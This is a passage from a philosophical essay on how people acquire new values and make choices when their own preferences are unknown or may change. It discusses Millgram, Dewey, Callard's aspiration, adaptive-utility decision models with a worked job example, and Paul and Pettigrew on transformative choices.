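An instrumentalist, who thinks practical reasoning only finds means to ends, can instead say that Michelle always wanted pleasure and has learned that trees are a good source of it. If so, she has made an ordinary prediction about what she will enjoy and has not acquired a new end.

Millgram thinks this confuses a guide with a goal. People who investigate a question usually end up with firmer convictions, but they were trying to find out the truth, not just to feel convinced. Someone who only wanted to feel convinced could spend his days listening to sincere-sounding salesmen, but he would probably find them less convincing once he realized why he was listening. Similarly, Millgram argues, people who seek out pleasures without caring whether the things they enjoy are worthwhile will find those pleasures hollow, and hollow pleasures soon stop being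 pleasures. Michelle can think about how she came to love trees without loving them any less.

He exaggerates how quickly hollow pleasures fade. Plenty of people enjoy a phone game for years while thinking it a waste of time. But he is surely right that Michelle wants something besides the thrill. If the thrill were all she wanted, she ought to be equally happy with an injection that produced it while the tree died.

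*Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, Buckareff's review of the 1997 book in which Millgram developed these ideas, illustrates the instrumentalist's case with a man who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness and concludes that it is worth drinking. On the instrumentalist's account, he may only have predicted that he will enjoy the next pint and combined this prediction with an existing desire for that sort of beer. Millgram accepts that some cases are like this, but replies that the explanation works only if the person has a desire that matches the prediction, and people who enter a new area of life often don't. Michelle, for example, had no standing wish to revive dying trees. Buckareff isn't certain that this reply is enough, partly because some conclusions reached in this way do look like predictions.

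The instrumentalist can also resist by appealing to Fehige's account, on which Michelle desired to revive trees all along if imagining it fully and vividly would have pleased her. The dying tree would then have only revealed a value she already had. Her story is consistent with this. But even if it is true, she did not learn what to pursue by finding means to ends she knew she had, and she would have had little reason to imagine reviving a tree before she came across the dying one. So even if she always had some deeper end, she still needed this kind of learning, though it remains open whether she acquired a value or discovered one.

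### When pleasure misleads

Aristotle blamed pleasure for most mistakes about what is good, because it "appears a good when it is not". Millgram agrees that pleasure can mislead, and gives drug addiction as a trite example. But he argues that eyesight can mislead too, as when magicians and pickpockets exploit it, and nobody concludes that we should stop using it.

The comparison is fair up to a point, but people have good ways to check what they see, such as touching a stick that looks bent in water. An addict who generalised from a hundred pleasant doses would have far more evidence for his conclusion than Michelle had from one tree. To correct him, we need judgments about the rest of his life, such as his misery between doses or the friends he has lost. Millgram allows for this, since he treats pleasure as only one of several indications that a thing is desirable. Practical induction can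 therefore survive the objection from addiction, but only if the person considers more than how each episode feels at the time.

Two other differences between pleasure and eyesight are less of a problem. Looking in the refrigerator twenty times makes a person more certain that there is milk, but the twentieth glass of milk is less pleasant than the first. Millgram answers that the twentieth glass really is less desirable, so the fading pleasure is accurate. People also agree more often about what they see than about what they enjoy. He replies that different things are desirable for different people. That is plausible about food and careers, but it makes mistakes harder to detect. If Ana's colleague loves being a partner and Ana hates it, she can't tell from this whether one of them is wrong.

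Millgram's method is most useful when a person can easily try a thing out. In *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, an interview about his work, he observes that people often learn they were wrong to want something big only by getting it and being disappointed. They would do better to first try the parts most likely to disappoint them. In her two weeks, Ana could sit in on a meeting with a prospective client, spend Thursday night checking a colleague's accounts, and read the papers for the next partners' meeting. If she came home from the client meeting full of energy, she would have learned something she couldn't have learned by comparing her ends, though she still wouldn't know what it is like to be responsible for the firm for ten years.

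### Trying out an end

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought people should treat their judgments about what is valuable as hypotheses and test them by acting on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he distinguished *prizing* a thing, which is liking it and being drawn to it, from *appraising* it, which is asking whether to prize it. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice-cream cone is prizing it. A woman who keeps getting stomach aches after eating ice cream has a reason to appraise it. She learns that she can't digest lactose and considers giving up ice cream, taking pills, or buying a lactose-free kind. She judges that the lactose-free kind will be best, buys some, and sees whether it satisfies her. If it does, she now wants something slightly different from before and knows why.

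Her judgment was roughly a prediction that if she acted in a certain way, she would value the result. That prediction could be false, because the lactose-free ice cream might taste of chalk, or she might find that she had only ever liked going to the ice-cream shop, not the ice cream itself. She could then try another solution or decide that she had misunderstood the problem.

Dewey thought people should not fix their ends before looking at the means. Someone walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch and looks for a way across. The only log long enough is narrow at one end, and her balance is poor. She also notices a bear on the far side. By now she no longer wants to go to the lake, or at least not today. If she had treated reaching the lake as a fixed end, she would have kept looking for a better log.

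One could object that she had another end all along, not getting hurt, and merely weighed one desire against the other. Dewey accepts that deliberation always relies on something the person already holds dear. But he replies that she can appraise whatever she relies on today on another occasion, perhaps because of what happens when she acts on it, and that she doesn't bring fixed weights to every choice. Suppose a man who has always bought cheap, hard-wearing suits needs one for job interviews. Should he care more about style this time, because he has to make an impression? Should he care less about durability, because he'll be able to afford something better once he has the job? He can't settle these questions by consulting his old priorities, because he formed them when he wasn't looking for this kind of job.

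An instrumentalist could say that the man wants to be hired and is adjusting everything else to that end. This seems true of the suit, but it is less convincing about a choice such as Ana's, where the end would be something like "a successful life" and she doesn't know what that is. Dewey's method, like Richardson's, survives the objection from deeper ends unless the objector can name an end that is definite enough to guide the choice and never comes up for revision.

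To use the method, Ana might begin by writing down a prediction that if she becomes a partner and keeps Tuesdays and Fridays free, then after a year she will be glad of the life this gives her. She will still be doing some careful work herself, and her sister will still be inviting her to supper. She should also write down what would count against the prediction, because the experiments on choice blindness suggest that she might otherwise misremember what she had hoped for and defend whatever she got. At the end of the year she would compare her life with the prediction. If the prediction had been wrong, she could give up the partnership, change her idea of success, or conclude that the problem had been this firm and not her career.

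Dewey's method deals with addiction better than simply generalising from pleasure does. He regarded enjoyment as a sign that something is good, but thought people should judge a thing by its wider consequences, not by how it strikes them in isolation. The addict's dose fails this test in the same way as the ice cream. Dewey also counted a person's character among the consequences, because what people pursue shapes who they become, and good and bad people enjoy different things. He therefore thought a person should ask whether she could approve of someone with the desire in question.

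He also has an answer to the worry about dropping good ends. If Ana stopped caring about her evenings to simplify her life, she would be predicting what that life would be like, and she might find that it was worse. But she would be judging it by whatever values she had by then. After three years without the choir, she may not miss singing. This doesn't show that she was right to give it up, and the method as described so far gives her no way to tell whether she has learned something or lost something.

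Calling a life choice an "experiment" also overstates what a person can learn from it. A chemist can repeat a trial and change one ingredient, but Ana cannot both be a partner and not be one over the same ten years. If she is happy in the job, she won't know how happy she would have been without it. Dewey accepted that people never learn the consequences of trials they do not perform, and concluded that even the best-tested value judgments are provisional.

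Dewey had another reason for refusing to look for a final answer, and it applies to the pill that would rank Ana's options overnight. Some philosophers define a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed. Dewey thought this leaves something out, because people who know everything have nothing left to find out, and finding out how to live is one of the things people value. On this view, wanting to skip to the end of the process is like wanting to skip one's life. This gives the development view some support but doesn't establish it. Ana may enjoy learning what matters to her and still wish this particular lesson were over. And even if people value the process for its own sake, it might not leave them with better values.

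### From what one likes to what is worth wanting

Millgram and Dewey both face the objection that experience cannot show what anyone *ought* to want. Michelle can learn from experience that she enjoyed reviving a tree and will probably enjoy reviving the next one, but it does not seem to follow that reviving trees is worth doing.

Millgram answers that Michelle does not jump from facts to values, because her reasoning is about values from the start. She begins by finding the work desirable and infers that similar work will be desirable too. She does not infer that the work was desirable from the fact that she felt pleasure, just as someone looking into a refrigerator does not start from the fact that she seems to see milk.

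This seems to meet the objection to the form of her reasoning, but it doesn't show that her starting point is reliable. We can explain why looking is a good way to find out whether there is milk, since light bounces off the carton and into the eye, but there is no agreed explanation of how enjoyment could respond to what is worth wanting. Millgram needs the claim that pleasure is evidence of what is worth wanting, which is stronger and harder to defend than Wentworth and Lorell's claim that it is evidence of what a person values. A critic can accept everything Millgram says about Michelle and still doubt the stronger claim.

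Dewey would reject the demand behind the objection. He denied that any standard outside human practice exists for checking what people come to value after reflecting and trying things out. On his view, someone who asks whether a thing is *really* worth wanting, after it has passed every test anyone can think of, is only asking for another test. Someone who believes in such a standard will think he has changed the subject, and an instrumentalist will think he has only described how some desires replace others. Richardson's method faces the same difficulty, since a set of ends can fit together well and still, as far as anyone can prove, not be worth pursuing.

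Ana can therefore only partly resolve her evaluative doubt about whether prestige is worth devoting her working life to. She can find out what she means by prestige, whether it fits with the rest of what she cares about, and what living for it for a while is like. She can do each of these well or badly, and an overnight ranking would involve none of them. She is unlikely to find proof that would convince someone who cared about none of the same things.

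All three methods also assume that she already understands enough to begin. She has to recognise a good specification, enjoy the thing when she tries it, or know what result to predict. Michelle was lucky that a tree could recover, and delight her, before she knew much about trees. People who take up classical music or philosophy often get little from their first attempts, and would give up if they trusted their early boredom. Ana may likewise need time to appreciate what she could come to love about running a firm. If so, two weeks of sampling partnership would mainly show her what it is like for someone who doesn't yet see the point of it.

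## Pursuing a value one does not yet grasp

A student signs up for a music appreciation class because she would like to love classical music. She doesn't love it yet, or she wouldn't need the class. When a friend asks why she is taking it, she says that classical music is one of the great things people have made, but she can't say much more than that, and she knows she can't. The philosopher Agnes Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that familiar kinds of reason cannot explain what someone like this is doing. Her puzzle runs roughly as follows:

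1. A person acts rationally only if she acts for a reason that she can appreciate.
2. The student's reason for taking the class is the value of music.
3. She cannot yet appreciate the value of music.
4. So she is not acting rationally.

The conclusion is hard to believe, because it would mean nobody could rationally set out to love poetry, a religion, or anything else they did not already love.

Callard doesn't think the student simply has some other reason, such as wanting a good grade. Paul Katsafanas (2019) explains why in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, which discusses the 2018 book where she developed her idea. A classmate who cares only about his grade would be happy to get it without learning to like music. The student wants a good grade too, but she would turn down any way of getting one that left her indifferent to music. Nor does she have two separate reasons, like someone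 who walks to a shop both for milk and for the exercise. Callard thinks a person who was already moved by the value of music and also wanted a grade would be a music lover who had strangely enrolled in a music appreciation class.

### A reason with two faces

Callard rejects the first premise. In her view, a person can act rationally on a reason she only partly appreciates, as long as she knows this and is trying to appreciate it better. Callard calls this a *proleptic reason*, from a word for anticipation, and says it has two faces. The *proximate* face is whatever appeals to the student as she is now. In *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (2018), an interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Callard gives slightly embarrassing examples, such as admiring other people in the class or having a fantasy of a richer life. The *distal* face is the value of music as the student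 will see it if she succeeds.

Suppose the student has to listen to a symphony one evening and is bored within ten minutes. She promises herself chocolate if she gets to the end, and imagines making an entrance at a concert hall. A music lover would need neither incentive. The chocolate keeps the student in her chair, but she isn't listening for the sake of it, since she could eat it without the symphony. She also believes there is something in the symphony to hear, so she listens for the return of the opening tune instead of reading a magazine.

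### Ambition, self-manipulation and drift

Callard calls the process of working to care about something new *aspiration*. It can look like ambition, but in the Conversations with Tyler interview she describes ambitious people as trying to satisfy values they already have, perhaps on a large scale. Ana could test herself much as the student could with the offer of an easy grade. Suppose her firm offered her a partner's title and pay without changing her work. If that would satisfy her completely, she is ambitious, because she already values standing and money. If she would feel she was missing something, perhaps whatever the senior partner seems to find in building up a firm, she may be aspiring.

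Callard began her book thinking that people could aspire to anything they could value, including being a gangster. But every story she told about an aspiring gangster worked equally well as a story about an ambitious one. She concluded that we count people as aspiring only if we think their goal is good. Krista Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, worries that this makes the idea too moral. Lemmy Kilmister wanted his band Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world, which they could work towards by turning up their amps and practising to play faster. It is hard to say what is good about being the dirtiest band, but Thomason thinks it is worth trying. Callard's restriction also makes her term less useful to Ana, who cannot tell whether she is aspiring just by examining her own mind. She would first have to know whether running a firm is worthwhile,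 which is what she doubts.

A person can also change their desires on purpose without aspiring. A man who joins a gym to become healthier might hope to come to like exercise. If he does, he has acquired the new liking for the sake of something he already valued. Another review of the book, The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, mentions taking a drug that reduces a craving for cigarettes. A smoker who takes it is reducing her craving to get something else she wants. The music student, by contrast, is trying to love music for its own sake by listening to it, however badly at first.

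People also drift into new values. In Thomason's example, someone starts exercising early because she has no other time for it. She begins to wake early on other days too, gets a head start on her work, and is surprised when somebody calls her a morning person. She may have noticed the benefits of rising early, but she never set out to become someone who values it. This is not aspiration in Callard's sense, because Callard requires aspirants to know what they are aspiring to. Thomason wonders whether most people change more like this, and suspects that academics overestimate how common deliberate change is.

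Aspiration also differs from returning to an old wish. In the chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager and finally left Wall Street for clown school. She points out that he had little to learn, since he had known all along what he wanted. His value was already settled, and he had only neglected it. An aspirant may have no such wish to return to, because her value is unsettled and her wants are still "a work in progress".

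### Values that do not follow from earlier ones

Callard must explain how a person can acquire a truly new value by her own efforts. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from values the person has, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, she seems to have acquired it by luck or through other people's influence. Either way, she has not made herself into someone with new values.

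Callard answers that the dilemma is a problem only if the earlier self sets the standard for the later one, as someone who makes a promise binds her future self to keep it. She thinks that in aspiration the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. The student measures her listening against that of the music lover she hopes to become, and she may realise later that she spent the first month listening for the wrong things. The person she is trying to be sets the standard for judging her present beliefs and desires, but these may still be what gets her to class, so Callard is not claiming that the future causes the past.

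That person's approval cannot be the only standard, because someone who has learned to love something worthless may also look back with satisfaction. Callard's claim that people can aspire only to what is good excludes this case by definition, but it doesn't help the student find out, halfway through, whether what she is learning to love is worthless.

The same reasoning leads Callard to disagree with Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from motives she already has. Philosophers call these *internal reasons*. He understood deliberation broadly, to include imagining what an option would be like. If Ana cares about her evenings and pictures a partner's week, she may discover a reason to refuse. Callard argues that the student cannot reach the value of music this way, because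 to imagine what music lovers hear, she would need the ear that she is taking the class to develop.

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical essay on Callard's book, discusses her example of Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is satisfied with how much she enjoys it, while Anne aspires to enjoy it more. Callard says that only Anne has a reason to take a class, and that this reason cannot come from the enjoyment they share. Wolfson replies that their motives differ because Anne is dissatisfied. Her dissatisfaction is a motive she already has, so her deliberation can start from it, and it can be strong even if her enjoyment of music is weak.

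Wolfson seems right that Anne has an internal reason to enrol. On Williams's view, she cannot derive what she will find in the class, such as the pleasure of following four voices in a fugue, but she doesn't need to know that to sign up. Callard could say that the value of music made Anne's early efforts worthwhile even before she could respond to it, while a follower of Williams would say that it became a reason for her only once she could. They still disagree about where Anne's reasons come from, but they can agree that taking the class was rational.

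### Whether the student needs a new kind of reason

Katsafanas thinks ordinary reasons are enough for pursuing a value one does not yet grasp. He once hated running, but he liked the challenge and the chance to be outdoors and clear his mind. He tried to enjoy the running itself. As it got easier, he had less reason to avoid it, and he noticed new things to enjoy, such as a sense of control over his own fatigue. At each stage he had enough reason to run, though his reasons changed.

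The music student may be similar. In September she is curious, admires some people in the class and wants a good grade. By November she can recognise a theme when it returns, and she enjoys that. Her ordinary reasons explain very well why it made sense to go to each class, but they don't fully explain why she would have been disappointed to finish with an A and no interest in music. Katsafanas thinks people usually act on several desires at once, so he can add that she wanted all along to appreciate music for its own sake. But then he has to explain how she could want something she understood so poorly.

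Katsafanas answers that people understand many of their aims poorly. A man arguing with a friend knows that they are arguing about who was at fault, but he may not know how much of his anger comes from old resentments. He is still arguing intentionally and for reasons. The student can say that music seems valuable to her, that people she respects love it, and that she is trying to find out why. Katsafanas thinks this is all the reason she needs. He notes that Callard's examples all involve things that other people already value, so the aspirant has somebody to learn from.

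He is also unconvinced by the argument that the student's two motives don't simply add up. A skilled athlete wants to win, but against opponents who might beat him. Tying his shoes together would give the athlete difficulty and playing against children would give him wins, but he wants a hard match that he can win. Nobody thinks a special reason with two faces is needed to explain this.

These replies make a new category of reason look unnecessary, but the student still differs from the man arguing with his friend. She knows that she is missing something about music and is taking the class to correct that, while he doesn't know about his resentments and might deny having them.

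### Interest, guilt and string quartets

Wolfson thinks Callard has misdescribed the student, and he offers two other versions of her. In the first, she has already enjoyed some music. Perhaps one piece absorbed her, and then she read a critic who had heard far more in it than she had. She takes the class because music interests her and she wants to hear what the critic heard. She can't say exactly what that will be like, but she knows why she enrolled. She already grasps part of the value of music, and that gives her enough reason to take the class.

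The second version is closer to how Callard describes the student, who believes that music is valuable but takes little pleasure in it and bribes herself to finish her homework. Wolfson suggests that she feels guilty about not appreciating music and wants to stop feeling deficient, which is an ordinary though unflattering motive. He argues that the two faces of Callard's proleptic reason are really two separate reasons, one that the student has and one that she doesn't.

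Plenty of music students must be like the first version, and Callard writes that people partly appreciate many of the values they do not fully appreciate. But she also says that an aspirant's ignorance runs "all the way down". A patient who doesn't know how to cure herself still knows that she wants a cure, whereas an aspirant, according to Callard, cannot be sure that she wants the value until she has stopped being an aspirant. Wolfson takes such remarks to imply that the aspirant has no grasp of the value at all, but they don't have to, because someone can enjoy the little music she knows and still be unsure whether she wants music to matter to her as much as it does to her teacher.

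Wolfson's account is less convincing about the middle of the course. He says that when his student loses enthusiasm, she can remind herself of what first drew her to music or decide that it isn't for her. But suppose she fell in love with a sweeping film score, and by the sixth week the class is studying string quartets. Remembering the film score won't make the quartets more appealing, and may make them sound thin. If she keeps going, she is relying on her teacher's opinion that they are worth hearing, and on her suspicion that she is bored because she doesn't yet know how to listen to them. Wolfson could call this trust and curiosity, and it doesn't seem to require a new kind of reason. Still, she is doing more than following her interest, because she is deliberately giving her reactions less weight.

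### Trying to like something and pretending to

Callard distinguishes trying to like something from pretending to like it. Thomason, who is largely sympathetic to her, agrees that they differ but doubts that people can easily tell which they are doing. Someone who wants to like yoga may feel relaxed after a class, or may only be telling herself that she does. Social pressure makes the difference harder to tell, because people think they *ought* to want some things, such as a diet of kale and no doughnuts.

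The student has the same difficulty when she tells her friends how moving she found the quartet. She might talk herself into liking quartets, much as the Swedish participants came to agree with their altered answers. She could check by noticing what she plays when she is alone and nobody will ask her about it. If she never chooses a quartet, she will know that she doesn't love them yet, but not whether she would with more practice.

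### Using a grasp one knows to be poor

If her critics are right, Callard has not found a new kind of reason, and people may acquire values by aspiration less often than she thinks. Her example still shows that a person can know her own grasp of a value is defective and be guided by that knowledge. The student takes her boredom with quartets less seriously than boredom with something she understands well. She looks for people who hear more than she does and compares their reactions with her own. As she improves, she depends on them less. Callard compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle.

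This helps with the problem of early boredom. If a partners' meeting bores Ana but she sees that the partner she most admires enjoyed it, she can ask what that partner noticed. But a person who always discounts her own boredom could spend decades on something that was never worth her time. Callard, in a passage that Wolfson quotes, allows that at some point it becomes fitting to tell an aspirant to give up. A friend of Ana's might find it hard to know when that point had come.

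Callard also thinks large changes of this kind make more sense as long processes than as single decisions. As Thomason explains, people who decide to have children have often spent time imagining parenthood and watching other families, and the moment of saying "let's go for it" comes partway through that process. Ana may have spent nine years learning what partners care about, but her firm still wants an answer in two weeks, and she has to give it without knowing whether she will come to care about those things herself. The philosopher L. A. Paul examines this difficulty in her work on transformative experience.

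Callard's account partly supports both the defect view and the development view. She calls the aspirant's appreciation of the value defective, and the student doesn't want to keep her poor grasp of music. Someone who holds the defect view can say that knowing about the defect helps the student only by prompting her to get rid of it, as knowing that she is ill helps a patient. But the student can't have her teacher appreciate music for her, the way a patient can leave the cure to her doctor. She has to use her poor grasp of music to get a better one, and her doubts about it are part of how she does this. If she felt sure she had heard everything in the first quartet, she would have little reason to listen again.

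## Choosing when one's own preferences are unknown or will change

Ana has to answer her firm without knowing whether she would like being a partner. If she were instead unsure about the firm, such as whether it will lose its biggest client, she could follow decision theory and choose the option with the highest expected value. Economists have tried to use the same method for uncertainty about oneself. It works well if Ana's tastes are fixed and she only has to discover them, but less well if becoming a partner would change them.

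### Trying a thing to find out whether one likes it

In the 1970s, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot suggested that people learn their own preferences much as they learn about anything else, by comparing how much they expected to enjoy something with how much they did and adjusting their expectations. Cyert and DeGroot called this *adaptive utility*. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) illustrates it with a shopper who has eaten plenty of apples but never a banana. She can smell the banana and ask her friends about it, but she can't taste it until she has paid.

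In Houlding's version of the theory, the shopper gives a probability to each set of tastes she might turn out to have. If there are two possible sets, θ₁ and θ₂, the value of an option *d* is the average *P*(θ₁)*u*(*d*|θ₁) + *P*(θ₂)*u*(*d*|θ₂), where *u*(*d*|θ₁) is how much she would value *d* if θ₁ were her real tastes. If she will only ever buy one piece of fruit, she should pick the one with the higher average. But if she buys fruit every day, she has another reason to try a banana, because she will then know whether to buy more.

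Suppose Ana has to choose between two jobs every year for ten years. Job A is familiar and worth 5 a year to her. Job B is new. She thinks there is a 40% chance that she would like it, in which case it would be worth 10 a year, and a 60% chance that it would be worth nothing to her. For a single year, B has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0, or 4, so A looks better. Over the whole ten years, she could follow one of three plans:

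| Plan | Calculation | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 × 5 | 50 |
| Always B | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 | 40 |
| B for a year, then whichever job she prefers | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0 + 9 × 5) | 67 |

Ana should therefore start with the job she will probably dislike. She expects to lose 1 in the first year by doing so and gain 2 in each of the other nine. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes this kind of exploration as an investment in information. An observer who assumed that people always choose what they think they want would wrongly conclude that Ana expects to like the job.

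With these payoffs, trying B is worthwhile if the probability that she will like it is greater than 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of years she has left. She breaks even at a chance of one in eleven with ten years left, but at one in two with only one year left, because she will have no time to use what she learns.

The result also depends on how quickly she can find out whether B suits her. Suppose B would give her nothing for the first three years even if it were right for her, as string quartets might give little to a beginner. She would then have to spend three years on the trial, and its expected value would be 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 35, or 49, slightly worse than never trying B. If she gave up after one bad year, she would do worse still, because she would have lost a year without learning anything about whether B was right for her.

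In this model, not knowing her own tastes only makes a person worse off. If Ana knew from the start whether she would like B, she could expect 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50, or 70. If the pill that ranks her options overnight revealed her tastes correctly, it would be worth 3 to her with the one-year trial as an alternative and 20 without it. This is the defect view, and it follows from Houlding's explicit assumption that a person's true preferences stay the same while her beliefs about them change.

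### Tastes that people never discover

People do seem to explore. In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had 140 people choose one of four musical styles 50 times, listen to a minute of it each time and rate how much they enjoyed it. About half chose among familiar styles such as pop and jazz, and the rest among traditional music from four parts of the world. The researchers estimated that people passed over the style they could expect to enjoy most in 44.7% of choices among familiar styles and 61.5% among unfamiliar ones. Some of this was a wish for variety, since people tired of a style they had heard too often. Among those hearing unfamiliar music, the people who explored most did not enjoy themselves more overall.

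It is easy to try a minute of unfamiliar music, but when something is harder to try, people may never find out whether they like it. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) show this with a mathematical model in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*. The consumers in the model change their minds often at first and then settle into stable habits, but not necessarily the ones that suit them best. They are less likely to learn their taste for something if it is rare or expensive, if they have to buy a lot of it at once, or if they think poorly of it at first. Poor and impatient consumers also learn less. *Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment with made-up goods in which participants eventually learned most, but not all, of their preferences.

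The model also predicts that people will become too pessimistic about what they haven't tried. If Ana overrates sailing, she will try it and find out, but if she underrates it, she will stay at home and keep underrating it. She could then say she prefers staying at home whenever asked, and pass the tests that survey researchers use for genuine preferences, while being wrong about what she would enjoy.

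Partnerships are rare and demanding, and nobody can try a small amount of one first. A sensible person may therefore never learn whether she likes them.

### Keeping options open

Ana's plan to try the new job depends on being able to go back. If accepting B meant keeping it for ten years, it would be worth 40 and she should turn it down. If her firm promised to give her the old job back on request, the offer would be worth 67. She should be willing to give up to 17 for that promise, even though there is a 40% chance that she will never use it.

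*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies how people choose between sets of options when they will later pick one option from the set they chose. If Ana knew what she would want, a set would be worth no more to her than the best thing in it. But someone booking a table for next week may prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only fish or one that serves only steak, though she will eat just one dish. Kreps proves that a person whose preferences between sets fit this general pattern chooses as if uncertain about her future tastes. For Ana, a year with only A available is worth 5, and a year with only B available is worth 4. A year in which she can pick either, already knowing which suits her, is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.

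The words "as if" make this result apply widely. Ana has a reason to keep both jobs available whether she is about to discover a hidden value, settle an unsettled one or acquire a new one, so nobody can infer from her wish for flexibility which kind of uncertainty she has.

The amount Ana would pay for flexibility doesn't even show how uncertain she is. Sadowski (2013) points out that standard models of this kind can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which tastes she will have. Suppose Ana thinks she is 80% likely to like B instead of 40%, but both jobs would matter half as much to her if she liked it and three times as much if she didn't. The single-job years are still worth 5 and 4, and the year with a choice is still worth 7, so she would pay the same for flexibility. Ahn and Sarver (2013) solve this problem by also using the choices people later make. If Ana faced many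 such decisions, an observer could see whether she chose B in 40% or 80% of them.

Ahn and Sarver also describe people who completely overlook some of their future tastes. They won't pay to keep an option they can't imagine wanting. If it has never occurred to Ana that she might miss checking accounts, she won't ask the firm to let her keep any clients.

Waiting has limits too. If Ana persuades the firm to hold its offer for a year and stays in her old job, she will still have both options but will know little more about being a partner. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) models people who learn how much they value something only by consuming it, so they sometimes give up enjoyment now to choose better next time.

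### When the numbers are not available

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that for some of life's biggest choices, nobody can fill in a table like Ana's. Her main example in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) is a couple deciding whether to have their first child by thinking about what it would be like. She compares them to Mary, a scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour but not what it is like to see red, so she doesn't know whether red will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Paul argues that a childless person is in the same position, because seeing and caring for their own newborn is unlike anything they have experienced.

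Paul's argument is about the payoffs rather than the probabilities, so in Ana's table it would cast more doubt on the 10 and the 0 than on the 40%. A person who has no reasonable way to value an outcome can't calculate its expected value. She might guess correctly, but only by luck. Paul adds that deciding not to have a child for the same sort of reason is no more rational than deciding to have one.

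Economists have rules for choosing without probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul replies that these rules still require assigning values to the outcomes. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can order steak to be safe, because she knows roughly how bad a plate of chewy seafood would be. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything like it, can't make that comparison. Describing the outcomes as "delicious" and "disgusting" doesn't help her, since she doesn't know *how* delicious or disgusting they would be.

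Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. It is *personally transformative* if it changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is normally only epistemically transformative. A *transformative experience*, strictly speaking, is both. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul's examples include becoming a vampire, having a child and becoming a lawyer.

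Critics have mostly attacked the step from not knowing what an experience is like to not knowing its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a case devised by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in which everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems perfectly rational to look. Their paper *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that a new experience resembles familiar ones in some ways, and that these similarities are often enough for a person to estimate how much she would like it. Elizabeth Harman similarly argues that someone who has helped raise a much younger brother knows something about what parenthood involves. Paul answers that parenthood may not be transformative for such a person.

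She also has an answer to the mystery box. She thinks an authentic choice about one's own life must be based on what the experience would be like for oneself, and people who rely on other people's ratings are not choosing on that basis. With this answer she seems to concede a good deal, namely that Ana could choose sensibly by asking twenty partners how they like the job, even if the choice would not be authentic.

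Sarah Moss's worry about testimony is more practical. Suppose 80% of partners are glad they accepted. Ana can conclude that she has an 80% chance of being glad only if she knows she doesn't differ from them in some way that matters. Perhaps most of them had wanted the job since college, and the few who hesitated as she has are the ones who regret it. She can ask about that, but she may not know which of her own traits to ask about. Her estimate is therefore rough but not worthless. She has also worked alongside partners for nine years, so she is much better placed than Mary.

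Paul proposes a different basis for these choices. Ana can't compare how the two lives would feel, but she can ask whether she wants to find out what being a partner is like and who she would become. She might rationally accept because she wants to find out, or refuse because she doesn't. In the ten-year example, Ana valued discovery only because it helped her choose a job later. Here she would value it for itself, so it could justify even a choice she can never reverse.

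Kauppinen objects in *What's So Great About Experience?* that finding out what a life is like is not valuable enough to justify choosing it, because much weightier goods, such as achievement, are at stake. This seems right about most large decisions. Ana would find out what bankruptcy is like by going bankrupt, but that isn't a good enough reason to do it. Curiosity may reasonably decide the matter when she has no strong reason to choose either way, but to know that, she must already have compared her other reasons, at least roughly.

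### Choosing for a person one is not yet

Even if Ana knew exactly how it would feel to be a partner, she would still have to decide whose preferences to use. She might dislike the idea now and love the life later. Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised this problem in 2006, before Paul's book. She wrote about *big decisions*, which transform the chooser's future self, are irrevocable or nearly so, and leave the chooser aware of the life she turned down. In her view, standards of rational choice do not properly apply to such decisions, because the chooser is deciding to change the beliefs and desires she would reason from.

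Ullmann-Margalit called making a choice of this kind *opting*. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, contrasts it with *drifting*, or entering a new life through inertia or circumstance, and points out that a person may be happier in a life she drifted into than in one she opted for. Ana's decision this month would be opting, but she may have drifted for much of the nine years that led to it. A review in *The Philosophers' Magazine* observes that Paul and Ullmann-Margalit both picture the change as following from a single decision, whereas Callard's aspirant works at it gradually.

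In *Transformative Choices*, Ruth Chang argues that standard decision theory can handle cases where something that happens after a choice transforms the chooser. She is more interested in choices where the act of choosing itself transforms the person, as making a commitment might.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew keeps the calculation but includes the values of more than one self. While deciding whether to adopt a child, he asked whether he should go by the values he had or those he would have as a parent. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes answering this by treating himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. In the theory he develops in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), each self assigns its own value to each option, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average of those values.

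Suppose Ana longed to be a partner when she was 25, has cooled on the idea since, and would come to love the job if she took it. Her selves might value the two lives as follows, with the last column giving the view of whichever later self that choice would produce:

| | Ana at 25 | Ana now | Ana in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the partnership | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Stay in her present post | 4 | 6 | 6 |

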